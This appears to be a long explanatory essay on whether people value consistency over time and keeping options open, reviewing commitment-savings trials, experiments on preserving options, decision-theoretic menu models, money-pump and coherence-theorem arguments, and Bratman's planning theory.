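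After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had raised their savings by about 81% more than clients in a control group, but this amounted to only 411 pesos, or $8, on average. Half the locked accounts received no deposits after the opening one. Ashraf and colleagues had also sent marketers to encourage a third group to save in ordinary accounts, and the average difference between this group and the group offered the locked account could have been due to chance. But clients offered the locked account were more likely than those in the third group to have increased their savings at all.

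Some of the women may have been hiding money from relatives rather than from their future selves. Ashraf and colleagues considered this and found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account. But many single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, so they too could have wanted to hide money from relatives.

Still, this trial is among the better evidence that some people want to be consistent and don't just happen to be, because clients had to choose to give up access to their own savings. The renewals are harder to interpret. Clients renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, but they may have done so because they wanted to stay bound or because it was easier to leave the money where it was.

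People who want to bind themselves are not always good at it. *When Commitment Fails*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of a later Philippine trial, reports that 27% of clients accepted an account that required regular instalments and 42% accepted one that restricted withdrawals. Clients with the instalment account chose their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% of them defaulted, according to the full paper of the same title. They had wanted to save and had foreseen that they might lapse, but they underestimated how easily, and the penalties they chose were perhaps too small to keep them paying.

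### Why so few people tie their own hands

Even in these trials, most people turned the commitment down. When other researchers offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed to quit, only 11% signed up. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) remarked that the market has produced very little commitment without help from behavioural economists or their students. He showed that this low demand isn't enough to conclude that most people don't mind being inconsistent.

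He considers someone who keeps putting off an hour's chore, such as joining a workplace pension, and loses $5 for each day of delay. The hour costs her between $0 and $40, depending on how busy she is that day, and $20 on average. She finds out the cost each morning. She has present bias, so she counts later costs at 70% of their true size, and she knows she does this. Should she commit today to doing the chore tomorrow?

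Laibson's equations imply that if she is left free, she will do the chore on the first day it costs her less than about $14.70. On average, the chore will cost her about $7.30 and the delays about $8.60, or about $16 in total. If she binds herself, she avoids the delays but may have to do the chore on a terrible day. Her expected cost is then $20, so she is better off procrastinating. With perfect self-control, she would do the chore on the first day it cost less than $20, at an average total cost of $15, so her weakness costs her only about a dollar.

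She would want a binding deadline if each day of delay cost her about $11 or more, unless it cost so much that she would act at once anyway. Even when she wanted the deadline, it would never be worth more than about $2 to her, so she wouldn't pay $5 for it or go to much trouble to arrange it. Someone who underestimates her own present bias would see even less reason to do either.

This model covers a single chore, and other cases could differ. But it shows that low demand for commitment doesn't imply indifference to one's plans. A person may sincerely want to act as she planned and still refuse to be bound, because she can't predict which days will be bad. This should be even more true of a career, where much more can happen. Someone who committed at twenty-five to never leaving surgery would give up the chance to respond if her hands began to shake.

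People may also get commitment without seeking it. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) argued that people sometimes join organisations that restrict their freedom because existing members seem to do well there. They needn't understand their own weakness. A trainee who picks a hospital because its surgeons seem content also gets its rotas, examinations and supervision by senior staff, which may keep her going through a bad year. An observer would see her as steady, though much of that steadiness comes from the hospital.

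### Steady interests, changing jobs

People's interests are quite stable over decades. Low, Yoon, Roberts and Rounds (2005) combined 66 studies that followed people's vocational interests, such as working with machines or helping people, over time. Stability rose sharply between the ages of about 18 and 22 and stayed roughly the same for the next two decades. People also tend to rank their personal values in much the same order over several years.

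Studies of how stable people's interests are mostly measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a group lost interest in art by the same amount, the usual statistic would show perfect stability. Stable interests may also explain why someone keeps to her plans, but they can't show that she wants to keep to them, because she has no temptation to resist. Her surroundings may help keep her interests steady too, since a nurse, for example, spends her days among people who talk about nursing.

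People's jobs look much less steady. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2023 that Americans born between 1957 and 1964 had held an average of 12.7 jobs between the ages of 18 and 56, nearly half of them before 25. But these figures count each spell with one employer as a job, so they don't show whether people kept to their plans. A teacher who works at five schools has changed jobs four times without changing her mind about teaching. A lawyer who stays with one firm for thirty years may have planned to leave for most of that time. Divorce figures have a similar problem. One partner can end a marriage that the other meant to keep, and a couple who stay together only because they can't afford two homes would count as having kept to their plan.

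Long careers and long marriages are weak evidence for a drive for consistency, because leaving a profession or a marriage is hard. By her tenth year, a surgeon has skills that are worth little elsewhere, a mortgage she needs her salary to pay, and friends who are mostly surgeons. Almost any theory of motivation predicts that she will stay, even one that assumes she cares only about comfort. Following people for whom leaving had suddenly become easier, for example because of an inheritance, would be more informative. If they mostly stayed, and said they were staying because they had set out to do this work, inertia would be a poor explanation.

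People also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported for the past ten. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only just become who they would always be. In one study, people would pay $129 on average for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

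One objection is that people may remember more change than occurred. The researchers compared their results with a separate survey that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that at least part of the error was in the predictions. Someone can also expect to change without knowing in which direction. A man who thinks he is equally likely to become more outgoing or less so should predict his present level, even if he is sure it will change. His answer would look like an illusion although he had no false belief. The concert prices don't prove there is an illusion either, because an old favourite may have stopped playing well.

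If the illusion is real, it complicates Ruthenis's account, in which people secure freedom and resources because they know they may change. The illusion also gives people a reason to make long plans other than valuing consistency. Someone who believes she will want the same things at forty as at twenty-five sees no conflict to guard against, just as the partly naive person in Laibson's model sees little need for a deadline.

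### Choosing a life, or drifting into one

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that everyone has long-term plans to keep, which the discussion so far has assumed. In the mid-1980s, in *Opting*, she described a kind of decision that decision theory handles badly because the decision changes the person who makes it. She called this opting. Someone who opts knows that her choice will transform her beliefs and desires and that she can't take it back. She also continues to measure how her life has gone against the path she rejected. A gifted young woman who must choose between becoming a concert pianist and a mathematician may be in this position.

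Other people change their lives just as much without opting. A convert feels she has no choice, while a drifter knows she is making decisions but never sees that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote in 1977 that a series of small decisions can gradually bind someone to a profession or a spouse, even though he never made "a definite decision about it". They also cited a study that found the same pattern in the careers of criminals.

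A person can have a steady life without planning it. For example, someone might take a summer job in an office, accept a permanent post there because she knows the people, and retire from it at sixty-five. She never chose a career early on. If many careers are like this, a drive to keep one's plans can't explain all of the steadiness in people's lives.

Ullmann-Margalit also explains why a sensible person might avoid making one big choice. The pianist can judge mathematics only by her present desires, but she would live with the decision under new ones that she can't foresee. In a note to her later essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends with children. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. It is hard to say whether he had betrayed his earlier wishes or outgrown them.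 By the standard used here, he could drop them without being inconsistent because something relevant had changed. But he had caused that change himself by doing what he had wished to avoid.

In such cases, she suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before emigrating. Researchers at the Max Planck Society give similar advice in *How people make life's biggest decisions* and call it testing the waters.

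Someone who tests the waters before a large decision is hard to tell from someone who drifts into it, since both move in with a partner first and marry later. The first person sees the decision coming and arranges to make it well, while the drifter discovers only years later that she has already made it. It is hard to separate them by interviewing people at fifty, because by then the drifter may sincerely describe her life as a plan. It would be better to ask people at the time what else they are considering, and to ask years later whether they still think about it. On Ullmann-Margalit's account, people who opted should still be comparing their lives with the alternative they turned down, while drifters should have no particular alternative in mind.

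## Do people keep their options open?

Ruthenis claimed that people steadily secure freedom for their future selves. If they did this well, they would give up more to keep an option the more likely they were to use it, and nothing to keep one they would never want. Experimenters have found that people commonly prefer to keep their options open, but how much they give up to do so often has little to do with what the options are worth.

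### What an option is worth

Economists call a set of alternatives from which someone will choose later a menu. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps asked how a person might rank menus when she doesn't yet know her own future tastes. He assumed that she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding some alternatives to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them to a bigger version of that menu is worth nothing either. Anyone who can rank all menus and meets these conditions, he proved, behaves as if she imagined several possible future tastes and picked the best item under each:

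value of a menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of that taste × value of the best item on the menu, given that taste)

Suppose a medical student thinks there is an even chance that she will enjoy operating. If she does, a career in surgery will be worth 10 to her, and if she doesn't, only 2. General practice will be worth 6 either way. Committing to either career now is therefore worth 6 on average. Keeping both open lets her become a surgeon if she enjoys operating and a general practitioner if she doesn't, which is worth 8 on average. She should therefore be willing to give up at most 2 to keep the second career available. If she were certain to enjoy operating, the option of general practice would be worth nothing.

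In Kreps's theory, adding options to a menu never makes it worse, but often doesn't make it better. We can therefore distinguish optimisation from a mere liking for options, because someone who optimises pays for an option only when she might use it, and stops paying when the cost exceeds the benefit.

### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested whether people give up too much money to keep their options open. Participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. They had 100 clicks. Clicking inside a room paid a random sum, 3¢ on average in the first experiment, while clicking on a door moved the player to that room and paid nothing. For some players, all three doors stayed open throughout. For the others, every click shrank the doors of the two rooms they weren't in, and a door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. One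 click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

The 157 players in this experiment switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish. The most profitable strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Switching cost the first group 8% of what they could have earned, and the second group 14%.

Players didn't know that the rooms paid equally well, so some of this exploring was sensible. Shin and Ariely therefore told some players in a second experiment that the three averages were identical, and gave others 50 practice clicks. Both groups switched a little less than players who had neither advantage, but the threat of losing a door increased their switching by a similar amount. Players whose doors could vanish kept visiting their least favourite room until about the 27th of their 50 clicks, whereas the others stopped after about ten.

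In a third experiment, some players paid a 3¢ fee for every switch, on top of the wasted click. They switched somewhat less, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the threat still had its effect. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of a switch. But by their own table of payoffs, a click in a room earned 10¢ on average in this experiment, so the fee raised the cost by less than a third. This makes the result weaker evidence that players liked options enough to ignore the cost.

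The last experiment is the most important for Ruthenis's claim because it distinguishes between wanting freedom and hating to lose something. Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a vanished door by pressing a button that cost 0¢, 6¢ or 30¢. When the button was free, a player who let a door vanish lost no freedom, because she could still return to that room at no extra cost.

| Version of the game | Average number of switches |
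|---|---|
| Doors stay open | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to restore | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6¢ to restore | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30¢ to restore | 12.1 |

Players with the free button still switched far more than players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear, and that a wish for flexibility matters less. This seems right, though they had only 91 players for five versions of the game. If the results are taken at face value, the free button removed about a third of the extra switching, so a wish for flexibility may explain part of it, but the sample is too small to show how much.

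Outside the laboratory, the players' behaviour might have been reasonable. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, treat a variant of the game as an explore/exploit dilemma, in which a person must divide her efforts between using the best option she knows and learning about the others. The rooms in the original game never changed, so a player who knew the averages had little to learn by going back. But jobs, friendships and shops do change, and someone who checks on them now and then will sometimes find that a poor one has improved, which she can't do once it is gone. People who brought this habit to the game would have played much as Shin and Ariely's players did. They would also have kept it up for too long. In the last ten clicks of the first experiment, when an open door had almost no future use, players whose doors could vanish still switched more than the others.

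### Liking to choose

People can also be drawn to a choice that nobody threatens to take away. In *The lure of choice*, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) offered people either a single item or a pair of items from which they would choose later. An item was more popular as one of a pair than on its own. Bown's (2006) doctoral thesis, also called *The lure of choice*, reported ten such experiments with 2,426 participants. The early ones used two good items and one inferior item that served as a lure.

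Suppose a tourist can either book a good hotel now or postpone the decision between an equally good hotel and a bad one. In Kreps's theory, the bad hotel adds nothing to the value of postponing if she is sure she will never want it. If she still postpones because of the extra option, she is choosing as though options were valuable in themselves.

The lure need not do harm. Bown and colleagues also found it in a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of four doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door among the other three, and the player may then stick with her first door or switch to one of the other two. Her first door still has a 1 in 4 chance of hiding the prize, but each of the other two now has a 3 in 8 chance. A player who switches because she likes having two doors to choose from is more likely to win than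 one who sticks, even if she never works out the odds.

Even the prospect of choosing seems to be pleasant. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, showed people symbols indicating whether they would soon choose between two keys or have to accept one the computer had picked. The outcomes were similar either way. People liked the symbols for choice more, and these symbols were associated with more activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward and motivation. But people can enjoy choosing without being willing to give up much for it, and they didn't have to give up anything to like a symbol.

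Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured this liking in money. Fifty people guessed which of two shapes would win them £10. The outcomes were random, so a guess was worth £5 on average. After seeing a computer adviser's success rate and fee, they could let it choose instead. An adviser that was always right and charged £2, for example, would leave them with £8.

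A person who cared only about money would have used the adviser half the time, but these people used it only 29% of the time. When the adviser was the better bet, they still decided for themselves 47% of the time, but when it was the worse bet, they used it only 5% of the time. On average, an adviser had to be worth about £8.15 before they were as likely to use it as not. They were slightly overconfident about their own guesses, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The results were similar when people were trying to avoid losing £10, so a fear of being to blame for a loss didn't put them off deciding.

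Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew what they were giving up, because their estimates of how often they had made the right decision about delegating were accurate on average. But a person can know that she got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones she got wrong, or that nearly all her mistakes came from keeping control. The evidence that people overpay for control is stronger. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could bet on their own or a partner's answer to a quiz question. Based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, people should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

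### Who would rather not choose?

A sizeable minority of people would rather not choose, though these averages don't show it. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) studied 1,422 people from around the world. They gave each person a series of choices between lotteries, adjusting one of the prizes until she valued two lotteries about equally and so had nothing to gain by choosing between them. Then they asked what she would pay to make that choice herself instead of letting a stranger make it.

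About 54% would pay to choose, 19% were indifferent, and 27% would pay to let the stranger decide. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted the stranger to decide would give up 9%. Freundt and colleagues obtained similar results with university students in a laboratory. The method depends on finding two lotteries that are equally attractive, which is hard with people whose answers are erratic. But the average payment was much the same among the half of the sample who had answered very consistently, so imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain it.

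In another version, people could leave the decision to a coin instead of a stranger. About 47% would still pay to choose, but the average payment fell by half. So some of what looks like a taste for choosing may be a dislike of having another person decide. Some of the people who would pay not to choose may find choosing unpleasant, while others may like leaving things to chance. Freundt and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which some people let a random device choose between lotteries for them, even at a cost.

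Wanting to make a decision oneself also differs from wanting to keep it open. A man may insist on choosing his own wife and still want the choice to be final. The experiments on delegation and on the pleasure of choosing therefore support Ruthenis only indirectly, because each choice was over within moments.

### People want the chance to change their minds, and like the result less

Reversible decisions are closer to what Ruthenis had in mind. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of their prints. Students who could change their minds about which print to keep ended up liking theirs less than those who could not. Yet students expected that being able to change their minds would make no difference to how much they liked their print, and in a further study most participants wanted that option.

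Most of the students asked for an open option, so this result doesn't show that people don't really value them, as is sometimes claimed. The students apparently failed to foresee that people come to like what they are stuck with, and that an open decision interferes with this. Reversibility is still useful, because a student who had taken home the wrong print could correct the error. That benefit is small for a print, but for a marriage or a job it could easily outweigh some lost contentment, so we can't conclude from the photograph study that people should make their large decisions final.

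Even so, following Ullmann-Margalit's advice to proceed in small, reversible steps may have a drawback. A couple on a trial run, for example, may keep comparing each other with other possible partners throughout the trial.

### When a smaller menu is better

Some people ask for fewer options, and Kreps's theory has no room for them. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed one that does. They gave each item two values, one for how good the person thinks it is and one for how tempting it is:

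value of a menu = highest (goodness + temptation) of any item on it − highest temptation of any item on it

Suppose a student must decide whether to take her phone to the library. Studying has a goodness of 10 and a temptation of 0. Scrolling through her phone has a goodness of 4 and a temptation of 5. If she leaves the phone at home, her menu contains only studying and is worth 10. If she takes it, she still studies, because studying has the higher total of goodness and temptation, 10 against 9. But she has to resist the phone, so the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. If the phone had a temptation of 8, its total would be 12 and she would give in. The menu would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu containing only the phone.

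With a temptation of 5, she prefers the smaller menu even though she would have stuck to her plan either way. People in the models of impatience restrict themselves because they expect to change their minds, but she does it because resisting is unpleasant. Some of the Philippine savers may have locked their money away for the same reason, so a demand for commitment isn't always a sign of inconsistency.

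The medical student valued a menu with both careers at 8, more than the 6 she gave to each career alone. The student with the phone valued a menu with both activities at 5, between the 10 for studying alone and the 4 for scrolling alone. The same person can make both choices, keeping both careers open and leaving her phone at home. Both decisions are sensible, but an observer who assumed she maximises her future freedom would wrongly expect her to keep the phone with her.

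A larger menu might also be worse because comparing so many options is tiring. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers who saw 24 kinds of jam were much less likely to buy any than shoppers who saw six. This effect has been hard to replicate. *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* describes three attempts to replicate earlier experiments of this kind, with 850 participants in all, and none of them found it. Too many options may still put people off under some conditions, but the jam experiment is not a sound basis for a case against keeping options open.

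People also postpone choices, particularly when nothing on offer stands out. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) reports seven studies testing whether people defer a choice when they are unsure what they prefer and no alternative has a decisive advantage. Someone who postpones buying a camera keeps every camera available, as well as her money, so deferral can keep options open even though researchers often discuss it alongside aversion to choice. If she expects to learn something by waiting, she is doing what Kreps's theory recommends. Otherwise, she may simply find the decision unpleasant. An experimenter could distinguish these motives by making the offers expire while she waits. She would then have a reason to decide if she wanted to keep her options, but might be relieved to see the offers go if she wanted to avoid deciding.

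### Marriage, children and careers

The plainest evidence against a drive to maximise future freedom is that many people marry, have children and specialise. Parents can't undo having a child, and a surgeon who trained for ten years can't get those years back to study law. Many people also celebrate these decisions in public, which makes them harder to reverse.

A defender of the drive to maximise freedom could reply that marriage, like a medical degree, also creates options, for example by bringing in a second income. Doing nothing removes options too, because a couple who keep postponing children may become unable to have them. These points are fair, but they make it unclear what maximising freedom would involve. If a married person and a single person can each claim to have more options, we need a way to decide which options count, and most people would ask which ones they might want.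 Kreps gives this answer, which makes freedom a means to getting what one will want later.

Ruthenis could accept this, since people can keep their options open in case they change their minds and still settle down once they are sure. On this more modest reading, people should pay for options only while they are uncertain. The doors experiments count against even this reading, because players kept paying to save doors after learning that the rooms were equally good, and they behaved in much the same way whether restoring a lost door cost 0¢ or 30¢.

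So people seem to follow a rule of thumb rather than optimise. The rule is roughly "don't let an option disappear, and don't let someone else decide", which works well in ordinary life but which people take too far in the laboratory. They also consider the odds. In the experiment with the shapes, they used the adviser about ten times as often when it was the better bet as when it was the worse one, although still too rarely.

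How strongly people follow the rule depends on the person and the setting. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the value people place on the right to decide, beyond its usefulness, varies with the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they stand to gain or lose. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* adds that this value also depends on how much people can control their environment. In one of its experiments, 36 people could either choose between two targets or accept whichever the computer picked, and the experimenters gradually raised the chance of a reward for accepting the computer's pick from 75% to 95%. This is the right kind of test for a real preference because it measures how much people will give up to choose for themselves.

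We don't know whether anyone makes such trade-offs consistently, as a real policy would require, because none of these experiments followed people from the computer games they played into their careers. Freundt and colleagues came closest to testing this, and their result is discouraging. They found that what people would pay to choose was unrelated to their scores on several psychological questionnaires, including one about how much they like to be in control. A better test would measure what students will pay to keep a choice open in several settings, then see whether those who consistently pay most also take longer to specialise or marry.

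## Does inconsistency cost enough to be trained away?

Learning from reward can remove a habit only if the habit loses reward, and evolution can remove a trait only if people with it leave fewer descendants. Anyone who thinks either process made people consistent must therefore show that inconsistent people lose out. Ruthenis must show this too, since he relies on the idea that others can exploit an inconsistent agent. The usual argument that inconsistency leads to losses is the money pump.

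### A money pump, step by step

Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and one pound, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. For the same reason, she then trades C and another pound for B, and B and a third pound for A. She now owns A again but is three pounds poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle.

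According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument has to show that in some possible situation, an otherwise rational person with circular preferences would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decisions she would face. A possible situation is enough for a philosopher asking whether circular preferences are irrational. But people can't learn from a situation that never arises, and few people ever meet a trader who exploits their preferences this way.

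The loss must also reduce reward. Suppose each swap pleases the woman as much as two pounds would. After the fee, each swap brings her a reward of +1, so learning from reward will strengthen her habit of swapping even as she keeps losing money. She will learn to stop only if the loss over the whole circuit eventually hurts. Even then, she could avoid this trader, refuse to pay for swaps, or revise one of her preferences. Only revising a preference would make her coherent, and the other two responses are probably easier to learn.

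### What the coherence theorems assume

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up worse off by its own standards. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite and argued that none of them proves that an agent must do this to avoid that risk.

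The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences in this way if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms: transitivity, independence, completeness and continuity. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Continuity requires that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Nothing in the theorem concerns losses or exploitation.

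Savage's theorem is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than her preferences. The Complete Class Theorem also concerns losing policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose the would-be surgeon is also a gifted violinist, and has no preference between a post in surgery and a place in an orchestra. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the surgical post would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. (In his example, a person must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it.) No utility function can represent her preferences,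 because it would have to assign the two careers equal utility, and the extra £100 would then give the surgical post higher utility, implying a preference she doesn't have.

A trader might still hope to exploit her. Call the surgical post A, the orchestra B, and the same surgical post at slightly lower pay A−. She may swap A for B, because she prefers neither, and later swap B for A− for the same reason. She would then have A− when she could have kept A. But her preferences don't force her to make either swap. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has left surgery for the orchestra, she can stay there but can't return to surgery at lower pay.

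Thornley shows that this rule won't make her act against her own preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose that after giving up A she must choose between B and C, and she likes B less than A. The rule tells her to take C, which would go against her preferences only if she liked C less than B. But then she would also like C less than A, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A.

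The rule doesn't help the woman with circular preferences, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. But a person who follows it can avoid exploitation without being fully coherent. What they may accept today depends on what they turned down before, which is a modest form of consistency over time. So even if the danger of exploitation did shape people's minds, it could have made them stand by earlier choices while leaving many gaps in their preferences.

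### A committee in one head

Before Thornley, Wentworth (2019) suggested in *Why Subagents?* that we can think of an agent with such gaps as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever topping it has, though it will accept adding the other. Wentworth thought that humans often behave like this.

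His model could explain a steady career without assuming that the person wants to be steady. If part of the young woman wants surgery and another part wants music, she will stay in whichever career she happens to enter first, because one part of her will veto every move. After forty years, this would look like commitment to an observer.

Wentworth originally claimed that such a committee need not lose anything, but he later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell describe two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. They value three of the toppings as follows:

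| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore get stuck with mushroom when two swaps would have given them pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each friend sometimes gives up his veto. Suppose that over 100 dinners, the friends have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy 20 times, and have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni 80 times. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom 20 times and anchovy 80 times. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his in a random quarter of cases, John's concession turns 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's turns 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They still eat anchovy 80 times, but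 the other 20 times they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. By the numbers in the table, each of them gains 20 points.

The friends in this example miss out on something they both want, although nobody exploits them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, if it can bind itself to do so. They admit that their argument needs the friends to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, and to agree about which offers are likely. They suggest that evolution or a training process might supply the foresight instead.

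Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the friends lose out only because they use their vetoes short-sightedly. Under a rule he called Caprice, they would reject any series of swaps if another available series was at least as good for both and better for at least one. If they knew that pepperoni was coming, they would accept anchovy to get it. If they didn't know, they would never find out what they had missed, so they would feel no pressure to change their preferences.

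This last step is less convincing for learning from reward, because a learner needn't know what it has missed. If it occasionally accepts anchovy by chance and then gets pepperoni, the value of pepperoni will spread back to accepting anchovy, much as the value of a smile spread back to the text message. Thornley granted that a training process might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But here the learner finds out that anchovy can lead to pepperoni, and it could act on that without deciding whether it would rather eat anchovy or mushroom.

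Filling a gap may not even reduce the number of missed gains. Thornley imagines an agent with a gap between A and B who picks A with probability p. In half of all cases, picking A means missing an improved version of A, and in the other half, picking B means missing an improved version of B:

probability of missing out = 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

The result is the same whatever p is, so the agent gains nothing by always choosing A or always choosing B. If the first kind of case came up 60% of the time, always choosing B would reduce the probability to 0.4. So an agent's gain from filling a gap depends on the opportunities it meets.

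One reader wondered whether an agent that followed Thornley's rule would gradually fill its gaps anyway, since every choice would restrict later ones. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) addressed this worry by proving that agents who follow a similar rule can avoid accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains. None of their gaps close if no new options appear, and some gaps always remain even if new options appear. If a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay.

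There is at least one theorem of the kind Thornley could not find, but it covers only a special case. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assumes a fully predictable world and an agent that cares only about the final state of that world. A surgeon's life doesn't fit the second assumption, because much of what she values happens along the way.

Grace (2021) made a more cautious claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and "force" seems a good word for what these arguments still support. Losses push an agent towards coherence, but the push may be weak, and the agent may avoid the losses in some other way. Even full coherence would not guarantee a steady life. According to Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, Bales denies that we could predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximised expected utility.

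### Plans save effort

Bratman defends consistency over time without relying on exploitation. In his planning theory, people need plans because their time and attention are limited and their actions have to fit with each other and with what other people do. A trainee surgeon can't reconsider her career before every night shift. Once she treats the question as settled, she can work out which exams to take and where to live, and her hospital and her husband can rely on her. The plan is useful in this way only if she doesn't keep reconsidering it.

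Suppose spending an evening reconsidering her career makes her 5 units worse off, through effort and lost sleep. In an ordinary month, she has a 1% chance of discovering a change worth 200 units. The expected benefit is only 2 units, so she should leave the question alone. If her hands begin to shake, the chance rises to 50% and the expected benefit to 100, so she should think again. A person who followed this policy would stick to her plans unless something relevant changed, which is what consistency over time requires.

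This doesn't require her to have a single utility function. If she has a preferential gap between surgery and music, either career may suit her, but three years of each could leave her qualified for neither. Once she has chosen surgery, she has a reason to continue even if she never ranked it above music. Thornley's rule would let her switch between the two careers every year as long as the terms never got worse, but a plan in Bratman's sense would not, so Bratman's argument better matches the drive Ruthenis described.

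But it is hard to justify sticking to a plan once reconsidering has shown that dropping it would be better. The savings in effort explain why she shouldn't keep looking for reasons to leave surgery, but not why she should ignore a good reason she has already found.

The consequences Bratman describes are also easier to learn from than those in the money pump. Someone who keeps reopening her plans will often waste fees, miss deadlines and annoy people who were relying on her, usually soon enough for her to connect these results with what she did. This would also explain why people don't care about being consistent in what they choose for lunch, where planning helps very little. However, she might learn only to leave settled questions alone, without coming to want a consistent life, just as people learn to lock their front doors without valuing locked doors for their own sake.

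### How much do people actually lose?

Researchers have found little evidence that incoherence harms people. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for studies of people with circular preferences and found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being repeatedly exploited because of circular choices among three or more options.

They also searched for studies of preference reversals like those that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, which an experimenter can easily exploit. Suppose a woman values bet B at $5 and bet A at $3, but would choose A over B. She buys B for $5, exchanges it for A, and sells A back for $3, which leaves her with no bet and $2 less than she started with. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four reported experiments that tested whether people lost money through their reversals.

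In three of those four experiments, people quickly learned to make fewer reversals. Cherry and colleagues found that people reversed a third of their choices at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. In a similar experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but two of 54 people stopped reversing their choices after three rounds. Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals in one group before the exploitation began and only one after three transactions. In the fourth experiment, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39%.

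So experience can train inconsistency away when the cost is obvious and immediate. It's less clear that these people became more coherent in general. Arkes and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people could learn from a market but nobody exploited their reversals. In one, by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, the usual reversal disappeared, but the opposite one became more common. People seem to have corrected the mistake the market discouraged, then made a different one. Braga and colleagues blamed a feature of their procedure, so this may not happen elsewhere. In another experiment, by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, people played for real money but nobody exploited them, and reversals did not become less common over six rounds.

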